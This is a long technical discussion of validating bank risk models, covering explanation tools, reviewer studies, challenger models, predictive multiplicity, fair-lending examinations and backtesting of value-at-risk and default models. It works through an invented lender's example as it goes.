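In a study with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, Blattner and Spiess used real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the researchers added some open-source tools. Each participant named the ten inputs that most affected each credit model's predictions. The researchers then changed those ten inputs in the direction that should lower the risk, and measured how far the predicted default rate fell. For comparison, they did the same with ten random inputs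 and with the ten inputs most correlated with the participant's choices.

Fourteen of the 16 lists based on SHAP did better than these benchmarks. Permutation importance and the remaining tools had mixed results, and some tools did no better than a random choice. The difference between good and bad tools was greater for complex models. The better tools mostly agreed once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

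A validation team could run this test on its own tool, because the test does not require knowing the true causes of default. It would expose a tool that was little better than guessing. But the test shows only that the model responds to the inputs the tool lists, and the lender's channel would pass easily because the model relies on it so heavily. The study could not go much further, because the data provider had masked some of the input descriptions, which left participants little chance to judge whether a model ought to use an input.

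### Whether reviewers notice

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a spurious feature that the reviewer does not already suspect. They used images because they could plant a feature in them and be sure that the model relied on it. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the tag instead of the bones. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature to other images changed the prediction to the class associated with that feature more than 85% of the time.

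When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the explanations generally pointed to it. The explanations were much less useful for a blurred background, which is hard to see even for someone looking for it. Methods that highlight the important parts of an image also often marked the tag in models that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess models that recognize dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible spurious features and told the others nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

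| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted image areas | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, even among people who had received no warning. But a 3 is neutral, and a validator who feels neutral about a faulty model will probably not stop it. Only one group rated the faulty model clearly unfavorably. Its members had received the warning and saw a measure of how much the model depended on concepts that someone had named in advance, including the planted one.

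A bank's reviewers have an advantage over these participants because the channel is a named column that they can see in the ranking, but they cannot see the vetting. The experiment also did not test SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the experiment's pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected spurious features. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a reviewer still has to recognize it.

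Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied a situation closer to a bank's. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of them worked with a GAM, and five used SHAP with a more complex model. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at age 38.

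Only four of the 11 participants showed suspicion about age 38, although the researchers had asked them directly about the relation between age and income. One participant saw the peak and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that three job categories were the same. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

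They did much better on one question, where ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. The problem was spelled out in the question, so the participants only had to agree or disagree. Similarly, people in the dog experiment did best when they knew what to look for.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw scrambled explanations that presented the least important inputs as the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but was no more likely to say that something was wrong. Only 18% of all participants gave the model a low rating for deployment. Some participants came up with reasons why the inputs made sense, even when the explanation was scrambled.

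These results probably understate what good validators can do. The participants were not validators, they had little time, and nobody asked them to find reasons to reject the model. More experienced people were also less likely to accept the scrambled explanations. Still, a bank's business experts may find it especially easy to invent explanations, because they know many reasons why a borrower might repay.

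Knowing the business helps more in catching the collections leak. The number of calls from the collections department would rank near the top of the list, and anyone who has worked in collections would ask how a new applicant could have received any. Reviewers who know how the number gets into the database can therefore catch this failure before launch. At the lender, reviewers would need to know that employers vet applicants, but the person who knows this may work in the partnerships team and never see the ranking.

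### Constraints and simpler models

Many practitioners would reply that banks should not use opaque models and then try to explain them. Sudjianto and Zhang favor models that are interpretable from the start and argue that these need not be less accurate. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* instead describes a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. It gives monotonicity constraints as one option, which developers impose during training so that raising an input can move the prediction in only one direction.

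Constraints prevent some failures. If the model's predicted income were only allowed to rise with age, the artificial peak at age 38 could not occur. But this constraint would probably be wrong for older workers, whose income often falls, so developers have to know the right shape of the relationship before they impose it.

A constraint does nothing about the lender's channel variable, because the channel has only two values, which leaves no irregular curve to straighten, and its effect already runs in the direction the lender expects. A constraint would also miss the collections leak, since borrowers whom the collections department has called more often do default more.

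Kaur and colleagues' experiments offer a partial test of simpler models. In the survey, people who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the work less demanding. When the researchers scrambled the explanations, GAM users also had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. The GAM was as accurate as the complex model on this dataset, at 90.7% against 90.4%. However, GAM users were no more likely to voice suspicions or to oppose deployment, and the participant who decided that the peak at age 38 made sense was using a GAM.

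A simpler model can also help if it has fewer inputs. Validators cannot investigate where 400 inputs come from, but with 12 they can ask whoever collects each one how it is recorded and what might change. The channel would probably be among the 12, because it predicts default well and developers keep inputs that do. Whether the validators then learned about the vetting would depend on whom they asked.

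### Testing the reviewer's explanation

A bank can also use statistics to judge whether a model should rely on an input. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest checking whether the input still predicts default among borrowers whose other recorded characteristics are similar. In their example, location may predict default only because income and credit history differ from place to place. If so, location will not predict default among borrowers with similar incomes and credit histories. If an input still predicts default in such a comparison, they consider it more likely to be a cause and would give it priority when choosing inputs.

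At the lender, this advice would lead validators to favor the channel. No recorded input captures the vetting, so the channel would still predict default after they matched borrowers on everything else in the records. They would then take that remaining association as a sign of causation, although the actual cause is the unrecorded vetting.

The same comparison is more useful for checking the head of lending's claim that partner-employer borrowers default less because they have steady jobs. If that is the reason, the difference in default rates should shrink when validators compare these borrowers with direct borrowers who have similar incomes and have been in their jobs as long. If the partner-employer borrowers still default at 2% and their matches at 6%, steady jobs are not the explanation, and the validators have a reason to ask the partnerships team what else is different about these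 borrowers.

The lender already has the data for this comparison, so its validators could make it before launch. If they were still unsure about the channel, they could ask for a version of the model without it. But they would do either only if they doubted an explanation that sounded sensible. Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound input only because nobody can think of a reason for it. In both cases, it helps to ask what would have to stay the same for the input to keep predicting default, and who could change it.

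## Challenger models: what a rival model can and cannot reveal

A version of the lender's model without the channel would be a challenger model, a rival that validators build or run to test the model in use, which bankers call the champion. Two models can score an applicant differently on the day she applies, so validators can investigate the differences before anyone has defaulted. Validators can build the challenger themselves before launch, or the bank can run it beside the champion on live applications or compare the champion with an outside model or score.

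### Where the rival comes from

To build a benchmark, a validator usually takes the developers' training data and fits a different type of model, such as a GAM where the developers used XGBoost. She applies both to the same held-out borrowers and compares their AUCs, their calibration, and their predicted default probabilities for each borrower. If the GAM does as well, the developers have to explain why the bank needs the more complex model. If it does better, they probably missed something.

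The American agencies asked for rigorous benchmark models in their 2011 guidance, which the FDIC (2024) also published. Developers who supply the challenger model have little reason to build a strong one. In 2026 the agencies kept only a brief mention of benchmarking, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the specific procedures among the passages they dropped.

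In a live comparison, the bank can let the challenger score every application while the champion makes the decisions, or let the challenger decide a random share of them. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) describes a version that repeats every month. The bank trains new challengers of four types, either on all data since a fixed date or on a moving window that drops the oldest loans. It then tests them and the current champion on the latest loans with known outcomes. The model with the best score becomes the next champion, subject to human review.

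Amed and colleagues replayed three sets of past loans as if they were live. Champions that were never updated lost 4%, 7% and 16% of their AUC. On peer-to-peer loans, the monthly contest had produced an AUC of 0.701 after twelve rounds, compared with 0.679 for the original champion. On small-business loans, where the rounds were quarterly, the AUC was 0.948, compared with 0.889. The figures for the third set, auto loans, are inconsistent. The winning models were trained on newer loans, so these gains mostly show the value of fresh data. Each new champion is also a new model that needs its own validation.

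When staff make the final decision, a better score may not change it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that measured whether a different score led to a different decision. Each reviewer saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. A bank whose loan officers often override the model could use the same design.

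The 2011 guidance suggested vendors' models, industry consortia and credit bureau data as outside comparisons. A bureau score would be the most independent comparison available to the invented lender, because the bureau has no data from the channel and builds its score from other lenders' borrowers. The score is also harder to interpret, since the bureau may define default differently or predict over a longer period. Trading desks can check a fast pricing model against a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day.

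### Measuring disagreement

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a PD above 7%. Its validators build two challengers from the inputs in the earlier example, the channel and missed payments. One uses both inputs and the other uses only missed payments.

| Applicants | Share of total | Champion | Challenger with channel | Challenger without channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no missed payment | 56% | 5% | 5% | 4.0% |
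| Direct, missed payment | 14% | 10% | 10% | 7.9% |
| Partner employer, no missed payment | 24% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 4.0% |
| Partner employer, missed payment | 6% | 3% | 3% | 7.9% |

The challenger with the channel agrees with the champion about everyone. A validator who built only that challenger would report complete agreement, even though the champion will fail as soon as the channel opens.

The challenger without the channel produces the same average PD as the champion, 4.8%, so comparing averages would not reveal any difference. But 6% of applicants are accepted by the champion and refused by the challenger, and all of them came through a partner employer and have missed a payment. When vetting stops, these applicants' risk will rise from 3% to 10%, more than anyone else's.

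Banks have to decide how much disagreement calls for an inquiry, because the agencies set no threshold in their 2011 guidance. They told banks to investigate the source and size of any discrepancy and judge whether it was within an expected range. A bank might open an inquiry when more than 5% of decisions differ, or when the average PDs for any channel, region or product differ by more than a percentage point. The lender's second challenger would trigger an inquiry under either rule.

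However, the inquiry would probably clear the champion. Past partner-employer borrowers with a missed payment defaulted at 3%, as the champion predicts, and the champion ranks past borrowers better, with an AUC of 0.64 against the challenger's 0.57. Once the channel opens, if the mix of applicants stays the same, the champion's AUC falls to 0.54 while the challenger's stays at 0.57. So validators can use the challenger to identify the right applicants to examine before launch, but past outcomes would lead them to prefer the wrong model. They would still have to ask why these borrowers default less, just as they would if they saw the channel at the top of a feature ranking.

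### Shared data and shared errors

US bank regulators warned in 2011 that a good match between a model and its benchmark could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". This usually happens because both models learned from the same records. For example, suppose the records include the number of calls from the collections department, which usually come after a borrower has missed a payment. A challenger that uses this input will have the same leak as the champion, and both will have an excellent AUC.

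A simple ratio measures how far two models' errors coincide:

H = P(both wrong) / [P(champion wrong) × P(challenger wrong)]

If the champion and challenger each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, the errors overlap on 1% of applicants, and H is 1. If the errors instead overlap on 6%, H is 6. The challenger then also misjudges 60% of the applicants whom the champion misjudges, so disagreement can reveal only the other 40% of the champion's errors.

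*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced this ratio, in a form that covers any number of models, to test whether models with shared training data fail the same people. The experiment used 1,000 German credit records and a large census survey. It compared sets of models trained on the same people with sets in which each model was trained on a separate random sample. Sharing data produced a higher ratio in most cases. Error rates were almost identical under the two approaches, so a validator who looked only at accuracy could not have told them apart. The models in each set predicted different things about a person, such as employment and health insurance. A champion and challenger predict the same outcome, so their errors probably overlap more.

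Adding more challengers helps less when the models' errors are correlated. If the errors of N models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model answering forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a champion with one challenger would be equivalent to about 1.2. Credit models may well have a different correlation. Using a challenger from a different supplier may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' language models also tend to make the same mistakes.

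Some overlap is unavoidable, though. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will agree more than chance predicts if some cases are harder than others. If a borrower with a secure job and a clean record defaults after an accident, every model will have been wrong about him. A high ratio therefore does not prove that the models share a flaw. Validators would have to compare it with the ratio for models they have reason to think are independent, and they rarely have such models.

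A challenger can reveal only errors that it does not share. It is useful against implementation errors if it has its own data feed. If the champion's feed delivers monthly income where the model expects annual income, and the challenger reads the correct figure from the original applications, the PDs will differ on the first day. A challenger that uses the champion's feed will receive the same wrong figure.

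### Equally accurate models that disagree

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied models that are about equally accurate but decide individual cases differently. They took the most accurate model h_0, with error rate R(h_0), and considered every model h in the same class whose error rate is at most ε higher. They defined discrepancy as the largest share of decisions that could change if the bank switched to one of these models:

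δ = max_h (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h_0(x_i)]

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the two models disagree about person i and 0 otherwise. A related measure, ambiguity, is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of the models.

On data about whether criminal defendants would reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed the predictions for more than 17% of people. The ambiguity was 44%. They also proved a limit on discrepancy. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

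δ ≤ R(h_0) + [R(h_0) + ε] = 2R(h_0) + ε

This limit is weak for lenders, because most of the applicants they refuse would have repaid. If a lender refuses 20% of applicants and 90% of them would have repaid, its error rate is at least 18%, so an equally accurate model could disagree with it on 36% or more of applicants.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measured disagreement between models on nine financial datasets, most of them about credit. Cavus trained up to 20 models on each dataset and kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best. On average, these models classified 6.2% of people in the larger class, usually those who repaid, differently from the best model, and 13.8% of those in the smaller class. Near the cut-off, 50% to 80% of decisions differed, but confident predictions almost always agreed. These figures may overstate the problem, because a 5% tolerance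 admits a model with an AUC of 0.73 when the best has 0.77. Cavus also used a cut-off of 50%, far above what a lender would accept.

Part of this disagreement came from the scale of the probabilities. When Cavus recalibrated each model with a two-parameter curve, disagreement fell to 2.1% in the larger class and 8.4% in the smaller. So validators should probably recalibrate both models before comparing their decisions. But on two datasets with fewer than 1,400 records each, recalibration increased disagreement because the curves fitted noise.

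Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less conflict. Their similarly accurate models agreed far more often than they would in the worst case, even when they weighted the inputs quite differently. Marx and colleagues had searched for the model that disagreed most. A validator usually builds one or two ordinary challengers, so will see less disagreement than they did.

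These results suggest that the pattern of disagreement matters more than the amount. Two equally good models would produce scattered disagreements near the cut-off. At the invented lender, every changed decision involves a partner-employer applicant, although only 30% of applicants are in that group.

Validators can also compare the PDs that many equally good models give the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) calls the range of these PDs the viable prediction range. A wide range is a sign that the data do not determine that person's risk. At the invented lender, the range would be narrow for the same reason that copies trained with different seeds would agree.

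### When the champion chooses the test cases

Even a long live comparison may not settle which model is better, because the champion's scores usually determine who gets a loan, and the bank can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the bank refused good borrowers whom it would have accepted using the challenger's scores, it never finds out. The comparison among accepted applicants is distorted too, because they all had fairly safe scores from the champion. Those scores therefore vary little, while the challenger's may still vary widely.

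The bank can correct this by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose the champion refuses 10,000 people and the bank approves 200 of them at random. Each of the 200 represents 50 refused applicants, so the bank gives their outcomes a weight of 50, adds them to those of the ordinary borrowers, and calculates both models' AUC and calibration for everyone who applied. If 30 of the 200 default, the estimated default rate among those refused is 15%, give or take about 5 percentage points. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) also describes a version in which the applicants whom the model rates worst have the highest chance of random approval. The weights then have to reflect each applicant's chance of approval. This version would probably increase losses, and it gives applicants a reason to make themselves look worse.

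Monedo, a consumer lender in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, according to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024). Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it accepted in the normal way. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have produced. If the average loan was $375, as assumed elsewhere in the paper, and nothing was recovered, the test would have cost about $200,000 in principal.

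In return, the lender learned that estimates of a model's AUC from accepted borrowers alone were typically off by 0.12, which is larger than most differences between a champion and a challenger. Kozodoi and colleagues then tried a cheaper method that requires no random loans. They assigned each refused applicant a random outcome, using an earlier model's score as the chance of default, and averaged the results over many draws. The typical error fell to 0.01. The method depends on the earlier model's scores being roughly right about refused applicants, which the researchers could check only because they had the random loans.

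The cost would be lower at a bank with safer applicants. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected result per decision by about 0.5%. But borrowers may also be harmed, because a loan they cannot repay may damage their credit records and make it harder to borrow again.

Random approval helps find cases where a model refuses people who would have repaid. It would do little for the invented lender, whose champion accepts too many people from the open channel, because their defaults will appear in the ordinary records.

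### Examiners as challengers

A challenger can also have a different goal from the champion's. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) looked for models that were about as accurate as lenders' own but treated racial groups more equally. Under the rules at the time, a lender could be liable for disparate impact, meaning a policy that unintentionally harmed a protected group more than others. It could defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need, but the defense was weaker if a less discriminatory model would have met that need.

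The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders, some of which used machine learning. Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants, and traced part of the difference to certain scoring models. They then used open-source tools to search automatically for alternative models with smaller disparities, keeping each lender's algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

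The bureau told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves, to record the business need each model served, and to explain why they chose the model they did. It also examined auto lenders, whose models sometimes had more than 1,000 inputs. These lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without asking how much it added. They also had not checked whether the reasons they gave to refused applicants matched what the models had used.

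These findings fit the research on predictive multiplicity, since a lender that looks only for accuracy can easily miss an equally accurate model with other advantages. But the bureau published no figures for the disparities or the accuracy, and did not say how many models it had reviewed. It called the alternatives only "potential" and did not report whether they still performed well on later data. Its account is good evidence that the lenders had not searched adequately, but weaker evidence about what a full search would have found.

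The bureau's basic expectations did not survive the change of administration, although a law firm's blog, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, had predicted at the time that they would. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. In April 2026 the bureau deleted the disparate impact standard, which dated from 1977, from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most of the approximately 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

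The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Two advocacy groups and two companies have sued to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged. Some lenders therefore still have a legal reason to search for alternative models. For a credit card lender in a state without such a law, the search is now largely voluntary.

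## Backtesting: statistical power and the wait for outcomes

When a champion model and a challenger model make different predictions about a borrower, only the outcome can show which was closer. Validators can backtest a model without understanding how it works, which makes backtesting attractive for learned models. But they need enough outcomes to tell a bad model from bad luck, and some outcomes take years to arrive or never do. Trading models are the easiest to backtest because a trading desk learns its profit or loss every day.

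### Counting exceptions in trading models

If L is the next day's loss, the 99% value-at-risk is the amount V for which

P(L > V) = 1%

Many banks calculate value-at-risk by historical simulation. They work out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 750 trading days, and take the loss that only 1% of those days exceeded, which is roughly the eighth-worst.

Bankers call a day on which the loss exceeds V an exception. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, but it may well have none or five by chance. If each day is independent of the others, the number of exceptions K follows a binomial distribution:

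P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of days, p is the intended exception rate of 1%, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of n. The Kupiec test, named after the economist Paul Kupiec, compares how well the intended rate p and the observed rate p̂ = k/n fit the data:

LR = −2 ln { [p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)] / [p̂^k (1 − p̂)^(n − k)] }

At the usual 5% significance level, validators reject the model if LR is above 3.84. With 250 days, LR is 3.6 for six exceptions and 5.5 for seven, so validators need at least seven to reject a model for underestimating losses. The test also rejects a model with no exceptions, whose value-at-risk is probably too high.

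The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, treats a model as suspect sooner. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* places a model in the green zone if it has up to four exceptions in 250 days, the amber zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold, because the bank multiplies its risk measure by 1.5 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2 in the red zone.

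The Committee also published the chance of each number of exceptions for models with different levels of coverage, which is the share of days on which the loss stays within the value-at-risk. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should.

| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
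| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended number of exceptions therefore stays in the green zone about 44% of the time, and one with three times the intended number about 13% of the time. With the Kupiec test's threshold of seven exceptions, the first model would pass about 76% of the time. Even a small shortfall in coverage can mean a sizeable error in the risk estimate. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a value-at-risk that covers 97% of days instead of the intended 99% is about a fifth too low.

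Lowering the threshold would catch more bad models but also flag more good ones. The Committee found no threshold that kept both kinds of mistake rare, so it included an amber zone, where the bank can provide more evidence about its model. More data would help. With 1,000 days and an amber zone that starts at 15 exceptions, a model with 98% coverage would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and few banks leave a trading model or its portfolio unchanged for that long.

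Even a daily profit figure can give a misleading count of exceptions. Fees raise the day's profit and can hide an exception, while trades made during the day can cause one even though the model doesn't cover them. Banks therefore have to run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had if their positions had stayed fixed overnight, and use the higher count.

A bank should explain any exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) lists possible causes, from bad luck and unusual markets to errors in the system itself. For example, a bank may have misreported the positions of an overseas office, or divided by the wrong number when calculating volatility, as JPMorgan did in a value-at-risk model in 2012. The Committee also recommends backtesting individual trading units, which can help a bank find the source of a problem.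 Backtesting can therefore catch implementation errors that tests on the developers' copy of a model would miss, if the errors are large enough to change the number of exceptions.

### How value-at-risk performed in crises

Researchers have compared the estimates of banks' value-at-risk models with the banks' daily results in three periods of market turmoil. Most of these models did not use machine learning, but they also relied on the future resembling their data.

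*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) studied six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The models were generally too cautious. At four banks, the average value-at-risk was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days. Only one bank had more than three exceptions (days when the loss exceeded value-at-risk), so a validator who only counted them would have found few problems. However, nearly all the exceptions fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt.

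The researchers compared the banks' models with a GARCH model, which predicts tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility. Their version used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its positions. At four of the five banks that had exceptions, the GARCH model's value-at-risk was 80% to 250% higher in those three months than in the three months before. The changes in the banks' own figures ranged from a 20% decrease to a 30% increase. The GARCH model was in effect a challenger model, and the comparison showed that the banks' models were slow to react.

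The same pattern returned on a larger scale in 2007. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. The banks had almost no exceptions before June 2007. After that, three had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. An accurate model would average fewer than one exception per quarter. In Europe, UBS had 16 in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*.

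Over the whole period, the exception rates at four of the five American banks were not significantly different from 1%, because the quiet years offset the crisis. A simple coverage test would have passed these four models. All five models failed tests of independence over the full period. These tests check whether an exception on one day makes another more likely the next day and whether the gaps between exceptions are too irregular. Clustered exceptions can reveal that a model has not adjusted to new conditions, even when the total number of exceptions looks normal.

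The banks' value-at-risk took months to adjust. On average, their historical data went back about three years and they updated it with a lag of about a month, so calm days continued to dominate the calculation. The backtest was also slow. If exceptions occur on 4% of days, a bank reaches its fifth after an average of 125 trading days, or about six months. At 10%, it takes 50 days. Losses during those months can be severe, and value-at-risk does not measure how far a loss may exceed it.

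O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended their study in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* and found that the models became too cautious again after the crisis. The traffic-light system does not discourage this, because it puts a bank with no exceptions in the green zone. But if a model is too cautious for years, people may come to trust it more than they should.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused another wave of exceptions in March 2020. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Federal Reserve, 2021) found that many market prices were far more volatile than in 2008, and that alternative value-at-risk models would have had about as many exceptions as the banks' own. This suggests that market volatility was the main cause. UK regulators took a similar view, and the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) gave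 banks temporary relief from the higher multipliers.

The models were still partly at fault. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) used data from individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the past ten business days predicted further exceptions, more strongly during the crisis than before. If the models had used all the available information, past exceptions would not have predicted later ones. So even when a backtest correctly signals a problem, validators may still disagree about whether the model needs to change.

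### Why default rates are harder to test

A credit portfolio produces one default rate a year, compared with 250 results for a trading model. Tasche (2005), in the Basel Committee working group collection *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, noted that ten years of default rates counted as a long series and that the capital rules required only five. A bank with thousands of borrowers has plenty of individual outcomes each year, but they are not independent, because many borrowers get into trouble together when a recession begins.

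The simplest test ignores this. If n borrowers have the same PD and default independently, validators can use the binomial distribution to find a default rate that the portfolio should exceed only 5% of the time. For a large portfolio, this alarm level is approximately

PD + 1.645 · √[PD(1 − PD) / n]

The number 1.645 is used because a normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. As n grows, the alarm level approaches the PD, so a bank with enough borrowers should be able to detect even a tiny error.

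To allow for defaults that move together, Tasche used the one-factor model that also underlies the Basel capital rules. It represents the financial condition of borrower i as

R_i = √ρ · X + √(1 − ρ) · ε_i

X is the state of the economy, which affects everyone, and ε_i is the borrower's own luck. All these quantities follow a standard normal distribution, and X and the ε_i are independent of one another. A borrower defaults if R_i falls below a threshold set so that the average chance of default equals the PD. The asset correlation ρ measures how closely borrowers' conditions move together. In a large portfolio, individual luck averages out, but the economy does not. The 5% alarm level becomes

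Φ{ [Φ⁻¹(PD) + 1.645 · √ρ] / √(1 − ρ) }

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number of borrowers no longer appears in the formula, because lending to more people does not reduce the effect of a bad economy on all of them.

Tasche's examples show how much this matters. For a PD of 1% and a stricter 1% significance level, the test rejects the model at 19 defaults among 1,000 independent borrowers and at 125 among 10,000, so the default rate needed for rejection falls from 1.9% to 1.25%. With an asset correlation of 0.05, the test rejects the model at 35 and 322 defaults, so the rate falls only from 3.5% to 3.2%.

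Backtests can miss errors even with several years of data. In one of Tasche's simulations, a bank with 1,000 borrowers predicted PDs between 1% and 6% over five years, and the true PD was half a percentage point above the prediction every year. When defaults were independent, two tests at the 5% level each missed the error about 37% of the time. When defaults were moderately correlated, both within each year and from year to year, one test missed it 86% of the time and the other 76%. The test with the lower miss rate also gave false alarms more than twice as often as intended.

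Tasche concluded that no really powerful test of calibration existed, and that correlation might make one impossible. A test that ignores correlation rejects too many good models, but allowing for correlation leaves it able to catch only obvious errors. He recommended using the binomial test as an early warning that leads to a closer look, rather than as grounds for rejecting a model. The study is more than twenty years old, but the difficulty remains because it comes from the small number of independent years of data, which a better learning algorithm does not increase.

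Validators also need to know what a PD is meant to measure. Some banks predict defaults for the coming year, while others estimate an average over good and bad years. Even a correct average will look too low in a recession and too high in a boom, so comparing it with one year's defaults can mislead.

### The lender's backtest

Suppose the invented lender backtests 10,000 loans made after it opened the partner-employer channel to everyone. As before, 3,000 of the borrowers came through the channel. The model predicted 60 defaults among them and 420 among the 7,000 direct borrowers, for a total of 480, or 4.8%. In fact, 180 channel borrowers and 420 direct borrowers defaulted, for a total of 600, or 6%.

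If defaults were independent, the alarm level would be about 5.2%, and the validators would reject the model because the observed default rate was 6%. But if the asset correlation is 0.04, the 5.2% threshold would give a false alarm in more than a third of years, and validators would soon learn to ignore it. The corrected alarm level is about 8.6%, which the observed rate is well below. Even if all the PDs were right, the default rate would reach 6% or more in about one year in four, so the validators would reasonably conclude that it had been a slightly bad year.

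The result is different if they test the channel separately. The model predicted 2%, the corrected alarm level is about 3.9%, and 6% of the borrowers defaulted. With correct PDs, this would happen only about once in 250 years. The validators don't know the true asset correlation, however, and the alarm levels depend heavily on it:

| Asset correlation | Alarm level for all loans (6% observed) | Alarm level for the channel (6% observed) |
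|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.04 | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.10 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.15 | 13.3% | 6.2% |

If the assumed correlation is 0.15, even the channel passes the backtest. But the direct borrowers went through the same economy and defaulted at 6%, exactly as predicted, so the economy can hardly explain why defaults in the channel tripled. Validators can therefore detect the failure by comparing the two groups in the same year, relying much less on the assumed correlation. This works only if the economy affects both groups similarly, which it would not if, for example, one large partner employer had just closed.

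But the validator has to choose the channel as a segment. If the validator instead divided the loans by region, age, loan size or product, each group might contain a similar mix of channel and direct borrowers, and the tests might show little. Manuge (2026), in *Multivariate Residual Estimation Risk*, describes a similar problem with mortgages in parts of Alberta that depend on the oil industry. A default model may include credit scores and incomes but not this dependence, so it would respond too little if the industry declined. A validator who did not think to test those areas separately might see only a small change in the national default rate.

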